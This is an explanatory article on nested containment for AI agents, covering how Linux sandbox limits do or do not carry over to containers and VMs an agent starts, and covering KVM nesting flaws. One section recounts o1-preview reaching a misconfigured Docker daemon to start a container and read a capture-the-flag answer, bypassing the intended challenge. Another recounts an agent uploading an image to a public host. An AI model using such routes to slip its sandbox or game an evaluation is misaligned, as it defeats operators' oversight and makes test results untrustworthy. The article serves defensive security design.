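# AI Agents That Launch Their Own Compute, and Whether Containment Follows

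## How containment works, and what happens when a contained program starts another

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Software around the model runs the commands in the model's output and feeds back the results, repeating this until the task ends or someone stops it. Operators commonly run those commands inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts file access, network traffic, permissions and computing resources, and is often monitored. Together, these limits are the agent's containment policy.

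Some agents can also create new environments from inside the sandbox. They start containers, virtual machines, cloud jobs or further agents, often because the task calls for it. Nested containment is when a contained program creates another environment that should itself be contained. The second environment does not always inherit the limits of the first. On an ordinary Linux machine, whether it does depends on how the program created it.

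### Why agents get machines, and then more machines

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent runs code in a container. The model requests a tool and supplies its arguments, the agent framework starts a subprocess inside the container to run the tool, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. The tools are compilers, test runners and package managers, which need a working operating system and a fair amount of memory. Across 144 software-engineering tasks with two models, setting up the container and running the tools took 55–60% of the total time, and the model's reasoning took the rest. The agent framework used about 185 MB of memory, while a single tool call could push the total to 4 GB.

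Claude Haiku 4.5 also spent 17.3% of its tool time on calls that handed work to a new agent instance (a subagent). GLM-4.7-Flash spent 98.8% of its tool time on shell commands, so the two models differed a good deal in how much they delegated.

Splitting work among agents can improve security as well as speed. In July 2026 the software company Red Hat published a design for investigating a failed online checkout, a job that draws on performance metrics, application logs and internal runbooks. A single agent would need credentials for all three systems, and a malicious log entry that hijacked it would expose all three. The design therefore gives each system its own agent in its own sandbox, with its own network policy, and deletes the sandbox when the agent finishes. Red Hat ran the design on a real cluster with simulated incident data. Using more environments can reduce the authority each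 one has, a benefit operators lose if they forbid agents to start anything.

### What each kind of environment shares with its host

A container is an isolated group of processes that shares its host's operating-system kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs make requests to it, known as system calls, to use files, memory and the network. Containers depend on isolation mechanisms built into the shared kernel, so a serious flaw in it can put every container on the machine at risk. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) set out to avoid this weakness.

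A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Programs inside it make their system calls to that guest kernel. The VM and its host share the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them separate. To break out, an attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, in one of the simulated devices or in the hardware. Brooker (2020) describes the traditional view as a choice between virtualization, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and lower overhead.

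MicroVMs are an attempt to avoid that choice. They are small, fast-starting virtual machines with few simulated devices, and operators often use one to sandbox an agent. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud division AWS built to run customers' short functions, gives the guest a network device, a storage device and a one-button keyboard for reset. It provides no graphics and no direct access to hardware. The short device list leaves less code for a hostile guest to attack, and the machine starts in under 125 milliseconds on the server AWS tested. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places containers, gVisor and Firecracker along a spectrum and notes that gVisor handles many system calls in an ordinary process outside the kernel, whereas Firecracker runs a full guest operating system.

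All of this concerns how hard it is for a program to break out, which is separate from what the program may do without breaking out. A microVM is hard to break out of, but it provides very little containment if the program inside has an administrator's cloud credentials and an open internet connection.

### Limits that a child process inherits

When a Linux process starts another process directly, the kernel creates the child and carries over certain restrictions from the parent.

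Seccomp filters system calls using a small program that a process installs and the kernel runs at every call. The program's result determines whether the call goes ahead, fails or ends the process. If the filter allows the process to create children, they run under the same filter. A process can add more filters if the existing ones permit it, and when their results differ, the kernel applies the most restrictive. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Developers can use it as one part of a sandbox.

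Landlock restricts access to objects, such as directories or network ports, where seccomp restricts kinds of request. Any process can impose Landlock rules on itself, with no administrator rights. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, gives the guarantee that matters for propagation: the policy stays on all the descendants of the thread that adopted it, and nobody can lift it afterwards, only tighten it. The design document is more exact. Each new set of rules forms a layer, every layer has to allow an action before the kernel permits it, and so, according to Salaün (2026), in *Landlock LSM*, a task can only move to the intersection of its old constraints and the new ones. For the actions that Landlock covers, one can write

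allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ rules the child adds,

which can shrink from one generation to the next and never grow.

Control groups limit resources such as memory, processor time, and the number of processes. They form a tree. A new process starts in the group of the process that created it, and limits nearer the root override anything set further down. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) allows a program to manage its own branch of the tree and add subgroups freely, because nothing in the branch can escape the limits on the branch as a whole. If an agent's group has 4 GB of memory and the agent creates ten subgroups with a limit of 4 GB each, the ten together still get only 4 GB. Zheng and colleagues use this property in their system, which puts each tool call in a temporary subgroup with its own limit, within the agent's overall limit.

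Inheritance keeps a policy from loosening but does not fill gaps the policy already had. Landlock's file rules, for example, do not affect files that a process opened before it adopted the rules, and a thread that restricts itself does not, by default, restrict other threads already running in the process. Older kernels also offer less coverage. Landlock added rules for TCP traffic in the fourth version of its interface and for UDP, the other common way of sending data over a network, only in the tenth.

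Whether limits carry over to a container depends on which program created it. A process can build a container for itself using namespaces, the kernel features that give a group of processes its own view of the system. That container is a descendant like any other, so the process's seccomp filters, Landlock rules and control-group limits still apply. However, Salaün points out that creating a user namespace requires no privilege and grants full administrative capabilities within that namespace, which lets the process reach more of the kernel's code. Landlock's twelfth version added rules to restrict this.

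### Asking a service for a machine

The other way to get a new environment is to request one from a control plane, a service that creates and manages compute for its callers. Docker's daemon does this on a single machine, the Kubernetes API does it for a cluster, and cloud providers have their own APIs.

Here the requesting program only sends a message to the service, which checks whether the caller may make the request and then creates the environment under its own authority. The new processes descend from the service or from another program it uses, possibly on a different computer with a different kernel. Because they don't descend from the requester, they don't inherit its seccomp filters, Landlock rules or control-group limits. The new environment has whatever limits the service gives it.

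For example, process A runs under Landlock rules that deny it all TCP and UDP traffic, and it starts a child, process B. When B tries to open a connection to the internet, the attempt fails because B inherited A's rules.

A then sends a request to a container service on the same machine, and the service starts container C. Suppose the service connects new containers to the network unless it is configured not to. C can now reach the internet. A still can't reach it directly, but if A chose the program that runs in C and can read its output, A can use C to get around most of the restriction.

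The kernel enforced the policy on A and B as written, and the service answered a request it had permission to answer, so nothing in this example malfunctioned. Keeping C off the network requires a separate rule. The operator can block A from contacting the service, or the service can refuse A's request or grant it without giving C a network connection. A firewall outside both could also block C's outgoing traffic.

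Denying a sandboxed program network access may not stop it from reaching the control plane. Services on the same machine often listen on a UNIX socket, a connection point that appears as a file, and Landlock's rules about TCP and UDP ports do not cover these sockets. A separate Landlock right, added in the ninth version of the interface, governs connections to UNIX sockets created by programs outside the sandbox. An operator who uses it to block the control plane's socket also blocks every legitimate request sent through that socket.

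Enforcing the rule in the service lets legitimate requests through, but the service then needs to know what restrictions its caller is under. It can identify the caller by a credential or user account, but it usually receives no description of the Landlock rules and seccomp filters on the calling process. Even if it did, it would have to translate them into settings for a different kind of environment. Checking only whether the caller may make the request is not enough. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, observe that the same authorized call to create a cloud machine can return one with a narrow role for the task or one with a much broader identity. The role or account whose permissions a running machine uses is called its workload identity, and in the cloud it can matter more than any limit on the processes inside the machine.

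Control planes can still support containment. The Red Hat design relies on the same separation between the requester and what gets created. A small program creates each sandbox from a default policy that allows software downloads from the Python package index and denies everything else. It then opens the connections that the agent needs, such as the metrics system for one agent and the log store for another. The sandbox's network access comes only from the resulting policy. This works because someone wrote a restrictive default and a specific policy for each agent. With a permissive default, the same machinery would give network access to any program that requested it.

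### Propagation and non-amplification

A limit on a program propagates if it also applies to whatever that program creates. In the example, the denial of network access propagates from A to B but not from A to C. A policy can also propagate in part. For example, a container service might impose a strict memory limit on C but leave its network traffic unrestricted.

Non-amplification is a rule about the total. A created environment may hold no more authority than its creator was allowed to pass on:

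authority(child) ⊆ authority the parent may delegate.

Here "authority" means the set of things a program can do, such as reading a particular directory, contacting a particular server, or starting a machine under a given role. What a parent may delegate can differ from what it holds. Suppose an agent holds a database password and has been told not to share it. If it starts a child process that inherits everything it has, the child gets the password too. The child is then subject to every limit on the parent, but it has still received more authority than the parent was allowed to give.

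Conversely, a program can be allowed to give others access that it does not use itself. Red Hat's dispatcher, the program that creates its sandboxes, never touches the metrics or the logs, but the operator has authorized it to give other agents access to them. The new sandboxes look like an escalation when compared with the dispatcher's own activity, but they are within the limits of what it may delegate.

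Non-amplification, the rule that a child program can have no more permissions than its parent, is not enough to preserve containment because it does not cover monitoring. If a parent's commands are all logged, a child with the same permissions but no log still satisfies the rule, even though the containment policy has lost the log that would have revealed misuse of those permissions.

The formula also applies to only one child at a time, so an agent with permission to run one small machine could start forty, each acceptable on its own. Control groups deal with this for memory and processor time, because the whole branch shares one limit. For machines started through a control plane, someone has to keep track of the total.

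### Two earlier statements of the problem

In 1966, long before AI agents, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described a computer shared by many users, in which each computation has a list of capabilities. A capability points to one object, such as a segment of memory or a device, and specifies what the computation may do with it. A process could start a second process that shared its list, much as a Linux child shares its parent's restrictions. It could also create a subordinate computation with its own list and copy selected capabilities into it. It could narrow a capability when copying it, say from reading and writing to reading only, but it could not pass on anything that its own list did not imply, which is a strict form of non-amplification. Afterwards, the creating process could suspend every process in the subordinate computation, examine its capabilities and remove them.

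Dennis and Van Horn also described something close to a control plane. A computation could call a protected procedure belonging to another computation, and the procedure then ran with its owner's capabilities, plus one that the caller supplied. This was meant to let many users work with shared data that none of them could be trusted to alter directly. As with a container service today, the procedure needed more authority than its callers to be useful, and safety depended on what it would do for them.

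Seven years later, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered the narrower question of how to run an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. Total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program, would be sufficient. Lampson thought this impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. His alternative, transitivity, requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program be confined too.

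Lampson treats confinement as a constraint that somebody imposes on a program while it runs, not as a property of the program, so somebody has to impose it again on whatever the program calls. The exception is the supervisor, the part of the system that manages everything else. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data and not to help any confined program that calls it to do so. The second condition is harder to meet. In the example above, the container service may be honest and free of bugs, but by this standard it still can't be trusted with the network limit, because it helped A get around it.

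Lampson's problem concerns data leaks, and an agent with its own machines raises other problems, such as computing costs and actions that nobody can stop. Still, the examples in Lampson's paper show how many forms a leak can take. One program encodes private information in the bill for its services, and another signals to an accomplice by varying the load on the machine. A containment policy can carry over fully to a new program and still allow leaks like these.

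### Five questions for any new environment

Whether containment follows in a given case comes down to five questions.

1. Who creates the new environment? If the contained program starts it directly, the kernel copies the inherited limits. If a service does, the service's configuration decides, and one has to go and read it.

2. Whose identity does it carry? A new machine may run with the requester's permissions, with a narrower role made for the task, or with a broad account that the service attaches by default. Network limits are little comfort if the identity can change them.

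3. Which network limits bind it? They may come from the parent process, from the service's default or from a firewall outside both. For process B in the example the answer was the first, and for container C it was the second.

4. Does monitoring cover it? A tool that records the agent's own processes will not see a container that some other program started. A virtual machine is harder still to see into from outside, since the host sees the hypervisor at work and not the individual programs within.

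5. Who can shut it down? Linux can end every process in a control group and its subgroups with one command, and Zheng and colleagues note that this holds even if the processes are busy starting new ones. Ending process A that way would also end B. Container C would go on running until someone with authority over the service found it and stopped it.

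## A model starts its own container: o1-preview and the Docker service

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning models. In the system card, a report on the models' safety tests, OpenAI (2024) described a run in which the model got a new container from a service outside its own environment. The case is old for this field, but it is simple, and it shows what a program can do through a control plane it was never meant to reach.

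### The broken challenge

The run was part of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that used over a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, from high-school to professional level. In each challenge, a player attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. The model worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools, and had up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.

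The model in this run was "pre-mitigation", a research version without the extra safety training that OpenAI gave the released one. Its hacking skill was limited. With twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, a version of about the same ability solved 43% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 7.3% of the professional ones.

This challenge was to find and exploit a flaw in software running in another container. A bug in OpenAI's evaluation system had kept that container from starting, so the task was impossible as set. When the model could not connect, it treated this as a possible name-lookup fault and scanned the challenge network. The scan did not find the missing container, but it found the API of the Docker daemon, which a misconfiguration had left reachable. The daemon, the service that creates and manages containers, ran on the evaluation host, a virtual machine.

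The model used the API to list the containers on the host, picked out the broken one and briefly tried to find out why it would not start. When that failed, it started a new copy of the challenge container with a command that printed the flag, and read the flag from the container's log through the same API.

The model never exploited the vulnerable software, which was the skill the challenge measured. OpenAI classed the episode as reward hacking, meaning that a model finds an easier way to a goal when a task is underspecified or should have been impossible because of a bug. OpenAI saw more of this in the o1 models than in the earlier GPT-4o, and thought their better reasoning contributed to it. In most of the challenges they solved, the o1 models used shortcuts that the contest organizers had not foreseen.

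### Why the new container was a sibling

When someone types a Docker command to start a new container, the command-line program sends a request to the daemon, a background service. The daemon creates the container using the settings in the request and Docker's defaults. According to Docker, the daemon needs root privileges, which are full administrative rights on the machine, unless it runs in rootless mode.

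The container that o1-preview started ran alongside the model's own environment rather than inside it, and inherited none of the limits on the model's processes.

The same thing happens when people deliberately give a container access to the host's Docker daemon. In *Running gVisor inside a docker container*, a thread on the gVisor users' mailing list, a participant explains that a Docker command issued inside such a container starts a top-level container on the host. File paths in the command also refer to the host's files, which can surprise a user who expected them to refer to the container's.

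Docker advises that only trusted users should control the daemon, because a caller can request a container with the host's whole filesystem attached and use it to change the host's files without restriction. Access to an ordinary daemon therefore amounts to administrative control of the host. o1-preview used this access only to start one container and read its log. The new container still broke the rule of non-amplification, because OpenAI had not meant the model to have any authority over the daemon.

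The Docker daemon's API was reachable from the agent's network, so the agent could use it to start containers on the host. Docker's current documentation warns that a firewall against other machines may still leave the API open to containers on the same host. By default the daemon now listens on a UNIX socket, which ordinary file permissions protect, and it refuses to start if someone exposes its API over the network without TLS, the standard encryption for network connections. OpenAI did not say which setting was wrong, so it is hard to know whether these measures would have prevented the incident.

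### Troubleshooting or power seeking

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting it expects from models. The details fit this reading. The model looked for a machine that should have been there and tried to repair it before working around the fault. Scanning a network is ordinary in a hacking exercise, and OpenAI mentions no instruction against using the Docker daemon.

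But OpenAI also wrote that the episode reflected key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as money, computing power and access, because these help with almost any goal. On this reading, the model found its assigned goal impossible, acquired access to the Docker host as an additional resource, and used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

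Both readings can be true, since one concerns the harm done and the other a pattern of behaviour. The evidence for the pattern is weaker. Instrumental convergence is a prediction about what agents seek across many tasks, and here a model used something it found in one task while looking for something else. OpenAI reports no attempt to keep or extend the access once the model had the flag. A better test would vary the task and check whether the model still seeks access to the Docker daemon when it has no broken container to investigate.

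The motive matters less for containment, because a helpful troubleshooter and a power-seeking agent could have sent the daemon the same requests, and it would have carried them out either way.

### Where OpenAI's security rested

OpenAI added that the security of its evaluation infrastructure did not depend on isolation between container and host or on the virtual machine's boundary, and that the infrastructure remained secure despite the misconfiguration. That claim implies that an agent in full control of the virtual machine, or even one that had broken out of it, would have met further limits, perhaps a firewall outside the machine or a lack of credentials worth stealing.

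Limits enforced outside the virtual machine apply to everything running on it. A firewall there restricts a container whether it is the agent's child, its sibling or unrelated to it. If OpenAI's outer limits were of this kind, they applied to o1-preview's new container from the moment it existed.

OpenAI did not name the limits, though, and the run did not test them. The model got the flag inside the virtual machine and, according to OpenAI, tried nothing beyond it, so the infrastructure would have remained secure even if its outer limits had been weak.

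The claim is also limited to escape, which was not the only thing that could go wrong. Anyone who controlled the daemon could reach the flag, so the challenge stopped measuring what OpenAI had built it to measure. A scorer that checked only the flag would have counted the run as a successful attack on the vulnerable software. Keeping a test's answers away from the test-taker is also a containment problem, and the boundary between container and host did matter for that. The same problem returned in OpenAI's incident of July 2026.

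### Giving an agent Docker on purpose

o1-preview got its access by accident, but many coding agents need similar access for ordinary work. Developers package a lot of software as containers, and an agent that can't build and run them can't test its own changes. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), a post promoting the company's agent sandbox, describes this need as routine.

The several ways to meet it differ in where the daemon runs, which determines the limits on the inner container, and in how much privilege the environment around the daemon needs.

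An operator can place the socket of the host's Docker daemon inside the agent's container. This deliberately recreates the conditions of the o1-preview incident, even though the container needs no special privileges. The containers the agent starts run alongside its own, limited only by the settings in each request, the daemon's configuration and any host-wide limits. The agent can also use the daemon to take over the host. Docker's *Architecture* compares the options and lists sharing the host's daemon as suitable for trusted tools.

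The optional sandbox for shell commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has this problem. The operating system applies file and network limits to each command and to the processes it starts, but Docker does not work inside the sandbox. Anthropic tells users who need Docker to list the relevant commands as exceptions, which then run with the user's full access, outside the file and network limits. These commands still go through Claude Code's permission rules, so a person or a second model may review them first.

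An exception that lets `docker compose` run outside the sandbox can be broader than it looks, because the command starts a group of containers described in a project file. Anthropic warns that Claude can write such a file and then run it outside the sandbox. The alternative is to let sandboxed commands reach the Docker socket, which Anthropic says effectively grants access to the host. On Linux, the sandbox blocks such sockets only if the user installs an optional seccomp filter.

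Docker-in-Docker runs a second daemon inside the agent's privileged container. The inner containers descend from the outer one, count toward its memory and processor limits, and send their traffic through its network connection.

The outer container has to run in privileged mode, which removes most of the restrictions that Docker normally puts on a container, including the seccomp filter and the profile for AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts what individual programs may do. Containers started inside it still inherit its limits, but few remain. The inner daemon can put filters on the containers it creates, but an agent that controls the daemon can request a container without them. Because the outer container still shares the host's kernel, a program with its privileges needs little more to take control of the host. Docker makes the same criticism in its post on microVMs, saying that the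 elevated privileges undermine the isolation the operator set up.

Docker's *Rootless mode* describes how to run both the daemon and its containers without root privileges, inside a user namespace. Administrative rights within that namespace do not extend to the host. This is a real improvement for a daemon running directly on a machine, since an agent that controls the daemon gets roughly the powers of the user account that runs it. Those powers may still be extensive if the account belongs to a developer with years of files and saved passwords.

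The improvement shrinks when an operator nests rootless Docker inside an ordinary Docker container. The inner daemon runs as a non-root user, but under Docker's instructions, the outer container still runs in privileged mode to turn off seccomp, AppArmor and the masks that hide sensitive system files. Rootless mode also lacks AppArmor support for the inner containers, and it supports resource limits on them only with the current version of control groups and systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines.

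**A daemon inside gVisor.** gVisor handles many system calls in an ordinary process outside the host's kernel, so it can give a daemon the privileges it needs without taking them from the host. The operator grants the daemon a long list of administrative capabilities, which gVisor's developers explain exist only inside the sandbox. gVisor itself never holds capabilities on the host's kernel. The daemon can also start privileged containers, and their privileges are likewise confined to the sandbox. This setup works on Kubernetes too, where the sandbox needs no extra capabilities from the host, according to gVisor's *Docker in a GKE sandbox*.

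The extra privileges Docker needs are for networking. It requires raw sockets, which let a program build its own network packets, and since version 28 it has also required a setting that lets sandboxed code craft arbitrary packets. An operator who turns this setting on should keep the rules for egress (traffic leaving the environment) outside the sandbox.

*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) presents a working example with three agents. One of them, Hermes Agent, ran in its own gVisor sandbox and sent code through a shared socket to a Docker daemon in a second gVisor sandbox. As with o1-preview, the resulting containers did not descend from the agent. But they all ran inside the daemon's sandbox, so controlling the daemon could give the agent control of that sandbox at most. Docker's default system-call filter also applied to the containers and stopped Hermes Agent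 from reading the kernel log.

Perot and Chen call gVisor "necessary, but not sufficient", because operators also need strong policies on when and what to sandbox, and gVisor does not help with those decisions. They recommend keeping credentials, and the program that decides on permissions, outside the agent's sandbox. Their own demonstration showed that a strong sandbox is not enough. When they asked another agent, OpenClaw, for a screenshot of a website, it could not display the image in its web interface, so it uploaded the image to a temporary hosting service and replied with the link. It did not need to break out of anything to do this. The upload was harmless because the screenshot showed gVisor's own public website, but uploading a private document in the same way would have leaked data.

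**A private daemon in a microVM.** Docker's own product gives each agent a microVM with its own kernel and its own daemon. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the agent has administrative rights inside the machine, and that Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it. Every container the agent creates is inside the same machine and so under the same boundary. The outer environment needs access to hardware virtualization but no control over the host's daemon. (Where the host is itself a virtual machine, this means nested hardware virtualization, which has risks of its own.)

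Network limits also apply to the agent's containers. All outgoing TCP traffic passes through a proxy on the host that enforces the operator's policy, and UDP is off by default. The proxy adds API keys to requests after they leave the virtual machine, so the keys need not be stored inside it. The operator can shut down all the containers by deleting the sandbox, which deletes the virtual machine they run in. Monitoring from the host is weaker, because it covers connections at the proxy but much less of what each inner container is doing.

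In its post, Docker promised "no path back to the host", but its documentation describes some. Agents often get extra tools from MCP servers, helper programs that follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A local MCP server runs on the host, outside the virtual machine, and starts any containers with the host's Docker. An agent that can get such a server to start containers is therefore indirectly using the host's daemon again. Docker provides a gateway that can check these calls against a policy, so whether the agent can do this depends on the policy's rules.

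An agent can also affect the host through shared files. If the developer shares a project directory directly, the agent can change build scripts and other files that run on the host the next time the developer builds or commits the project. Docker advises reviewing these files like a contribution from an untrusted stranger. It also offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy. This protects the original from changes, but the agent can still read everything in the directory, including files with passwords that the developer kept out of version control.

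Of these arrangements, only gVisor and the microVM suit an agent that nobody fully trusts, because the agent can have complete control of a daemon without also controlling the host. They take more resources to run or more work to set up. Docker acknowledges the overhead of a virtual machine and a daemon for every sandbox, although it also writes that "There is no tradeoff". Perot and Chen say gVisor is relatively hard to build into existing applications, which is one reason they give for not putting each of Hermes Agent's tool calls in a separate gVisor sandbox in their demonstration.

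### A sandbox that gets weaker inside a container

Some operators run a sandboxed agent inside a container for extra protection, but the container can interfere with the sandbox. On Linux, Claude Code builds its command sandbox with bubblewrap, a tool that isolates programs without needing administrator rights. Bubblewrap normally sets up a fresh copy of `/proc`, the directory through which Linux provides information about running processes. It can't do this in an unprivileged container, so sandboxed commands fail.

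Anthropic provides a setting called `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` for this situation. It makes the sandbox reuse the container's existing `/proc`, so commands can see process information that a fresh `/proc` would hide. Anthropic warns that the setting "considerably weakens security" and advises using it only when the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs.

A container may also lack the packages that the sandbox depends on. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox, which leaves the container as the only layer of isolation. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead.

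The outer layer also covers more than Claude Code's command sandbox, which does not apply to Claude's built-in file tools or to the helper programs that Claude Code starts. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox program, so that commands, file tools and helper programs are all behind one boundary.

### Memory limits that nest

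Control groups don't have this problem with nesting, since a subgroup can't exceed its parent group's limit. This is useful for coding agents, because a single limit for the whole container suits them badly.

Zheng and colleagues measured memory use across 144 tasks. In the most extreme task, it peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB, and the peak was over within seconds. A limit set at the peak leaves more than 90% of the memory idle. A limit near the average leads the kernel to kill processes during a burst, and the agent can lose minutes of accumulated work. Memory use also depends heavily on the command. Git operations used 13.5 MB on average, while the spikes from running tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 518 MB at the 95th percentile.

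This is why the AgentCgroup system limits each tool call separately. Before a command runs, the agent can declare whether it expects to need a lot of memory or a little, and the system sets a soft limit to match. If memory runs short, the system slows low-priority work, then freezes it, and kills it only as a last resort. After a kill, the agent gets a plain-language message that reports peak memory use and suggests trying something smaller. An operator can accept these declarations without trusting the agent, since a false one can't raise the parent group's limit.

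In a first evaluation, Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded memory use from three agent runs at the same time, at fifty times the original speed. Together the runs needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one of them without AgentCgroup, but all three finished with it. In a second test with 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup cut the high-priority run's 95th-percentile delay in getting memory by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds. The tests used a prototype on a modified kernel and recordings from a single agent framework rather than live agents.

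Control groups limit the resources a program can use, but according to Docker they do not keep one container from accessing another's data. The agent's memory limit also does not apply to containers it requests from the host's daemon, because by default they start outside the agent's branch of the control group tree. If the daemon instead runs inside the agent's own container or virtual machine, the memory used by every container the agent starts counts toward that environment's allotment.

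## Virtual machines inside virtual machines: the KVM flaws of 2026

A microVM keeps an agent's containers behind a hypervisor. But many operators rent their computers from a cloud provider, and a rented computer is usually already a virtual machine. Running a microVM on it puts one virtual machine inside another, which is called nested virtualization and is one form of nested containment. In July and August 2026, the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed two flaws in KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. Both were in code that KVM uses for nesting, and either could let a program in a rented machine take over the physical computer underneath.

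### Three levels

The Linux kernel documentation's *Running nested guests with KVM* numbers the levels of nesting. L0 is the physical computer and its hypervisor. L1 is a virtual machine on L0 that runs its own hypervisor, and L2 is a virtual machine that L1 starts. If a company rents a virtual machine from Google and gives each of its agents a microVM there, Google runs L0, the company runs L1, and each microVM is an L2.

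Nesting propagates the provider's controls well. L2 draws its memory and processor time from L1's share, and its network traffic normally leaves through L1's connection, so the provider's limits on L1 also apply to L2. Deleting L1 also ends L2. A second machine requested from the provider, however, would not inherit L1's limits, as with o1-preview's new container.

Monitoring is harder, as with any virtual machine. The kernel's developers warn that finding a fault in a nested setup can require searching logs on all three levels.

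### What L0 has to do for L2

In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out conditions under which a computer can run virtual machines. They called an instruction sensitive if it changes the machine's resources or mode, or if its result depends on them. When a guest runs a sensitive instruction, it must cause a trap, meaning that the processor stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor can then let the guest run all other instructions directly on the processor.

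Popek and Goldberg also proved that if a computer meets this condition, and someone can write a hypervisor for it that does not depend on timing, that hypervisor can run inside one of its own virtual machines. The inner copy runs on a virtual machine that behaves like the real computer but is slower and has less memory.

Intel and AMD added hardware support for virtual machines to their processors, but only for one level. *The Turtles Project* (Ben-Yehuda, Day and colleagues, 2010) showed how to run several unmodified hypervisors on top of KVM despite this limit. IBM Research, where much of the team worked, describes the project as the foundation of nesting in KVM today.

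Since the processor supports only one hypervisor, every trap in L2 goes to L0 first. If L1 should handle the event, L0 presents it to L1 as if the hardware had delivered it. L1 responds using instructions reserved for hypervisors, many of which also trap to L0, so one event in L2 can cause a long series of switches between levels. In *Accelerating Nested Virtualization with HyperTurtle*, Ben Zur, Krebs and colleagues identify these switches as the main source of overhead in nesting. The Turtles team kept the slowdown to 6–8% for common workloads, while Google Cloud tells customers to expect 10% or more.

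Memory needs similar work. L1 keeps a table, f, that maps each address in L2's memory to an address in L1's memory. L0 keeps a table, g, that maps L1's addresses to physical memory. The processor has no hardware for following both tables in a row, so L0 combines them into a third,

h(x) = g(f(x)),

and gives that one to the processor. When L1 changes f or L0 changes g, some entries in h go out of date, and L0 has to find and replace them. KVM does this in its shadow MMU, a software counterpart of the memory management unit, the part of a processor that translates addresses.

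Nesting therefore adds code to the outermost boundary, which protects the provider and its other customers. That code runs in the host's kernel and works on tables that L1, which may be hostile, can write. On modern processors, a host that doesn't offer nesting hardly uses this code, because the hardware can translate an ordinary guest's memory by itself. Firecracker simulates fewer devices, but that doesn't remove this code, which is part of KVM.

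L0 must also track a lot of extra state. On AMD machines, according to the Linux kernel documentation, moving a running L1 to another host while it has an L2 causes undefined behaviour. The operator can then no longer consider L1 "stable or secure" and must restart it. Even so, Linux has enabled nesting by default for Intel and AMD since version 4.20, though some distributions override this.

### Januscape and Zapscape

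Kim named the two flaws Januscape and Zapscape. Both are use-after-free errors in the shadow MMU, in which the kernel frees memory and later uses it as if it still held the old data. The details below come from Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026), written for users of its open-source cloud platform, from Red Hat's *KVM* (2026), and from The Hacker News.

| | Januscape | Zapscape |
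|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-53359 | CVE-2026-64561 |
| Public disclosure | July 6, 2026 | August 6, 2026 |
| Processors | Intel and AMD | Intel and AMD |
| Preconditions | Root in L1, on a host that offers nesting | The same, plus a particular processor configuration on Intel |
| Worst effect | Control of the host | Control of the host |
| In the kernel since | 2010 | 2008, but dangerous only since 2020 |
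| Fixed kernels include | 6.1.177, 6.6.144, 6.12.95, 6.18.38, 7.1.3 | 6.6.148, 6.12.101, 6.18.42, 7.1.6 |

Januscape went unnoticed for sixteen years. The mistake behind Zapscape dates from 2008, but it did little harm until Linux 5.9 added an assumption elsewhere in KVM that the mistake could violate. A reviewer who found it before that change could reasonably have thought it harmless.

According to Kim in SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems*, someone who rents a single machine could use Januscape to crash the host, taking down every other customer's machine on it, or to run code on the host as root and take over all of them. A customer who doesn't use nesting can still be at risk, because another customer on the same server might use it. Google Cloud warned in its *Security bulletins* (2026) that Januscape potentially exposed any x86 virtual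 machine on an Intel server that supports nesting.

A kernel update on L0 fixes both flaws, but cloud customers can't install it themselves. Google patched its running hosts without restarting customers' machines, but others were slower. Fixed versions of the main kernel came out two days before Kim disclosed Januscape, but on the day of the disclosure, Talos Linux, which most Cozystack clusters run on, had no image with a fixed kernel. Five days later, Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, listed fixes as pending for all seven affected Ubuntu releases. When Zapscape became public, Debian still listed its main releases as vulnerable. Until fixes were available, operators could protect themselves by turning nesting off.

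Kim demonstrated Januscape in kvmCTF, a Google bug-bounty program that offers up to $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine. The code Kim then published crashes the host. Arnold mentions reports that a full exploit also exists. For Zapscape, Kim published a complete demonstration that targets AMD's form of nesting and creates a file on the host as root. Kim recommends running it on emulated hardware. According to The Hacker News, Kim described it as "not a weaponized exploit that runs immediately" in cloud environments, and adapting it would take further work.

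Kim showed that the boundary could fail, but nobody has publicly demonstrated either attack against a commercial cloud's production hosts. Google, which had added monitoring for Januscape attempts to its hosts, found no sign that anyone had exploited either flaw. That is good evidence about Google but weaker evidence about smaller operators who may not have been looking.

### Why "requires guest root" is little comfort

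Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* describes the attacker as someone with privileged access inside the guest. Root gives an attacker full control of an office computer, but a customer who rents a virtual machine gets root on the first day, and the hypervisor is supposed to contain them anyway. Cozystack wrote that the attack needs two things "a tenant already has": root in their own machine and nested virtualization, which its platform turned on by default.

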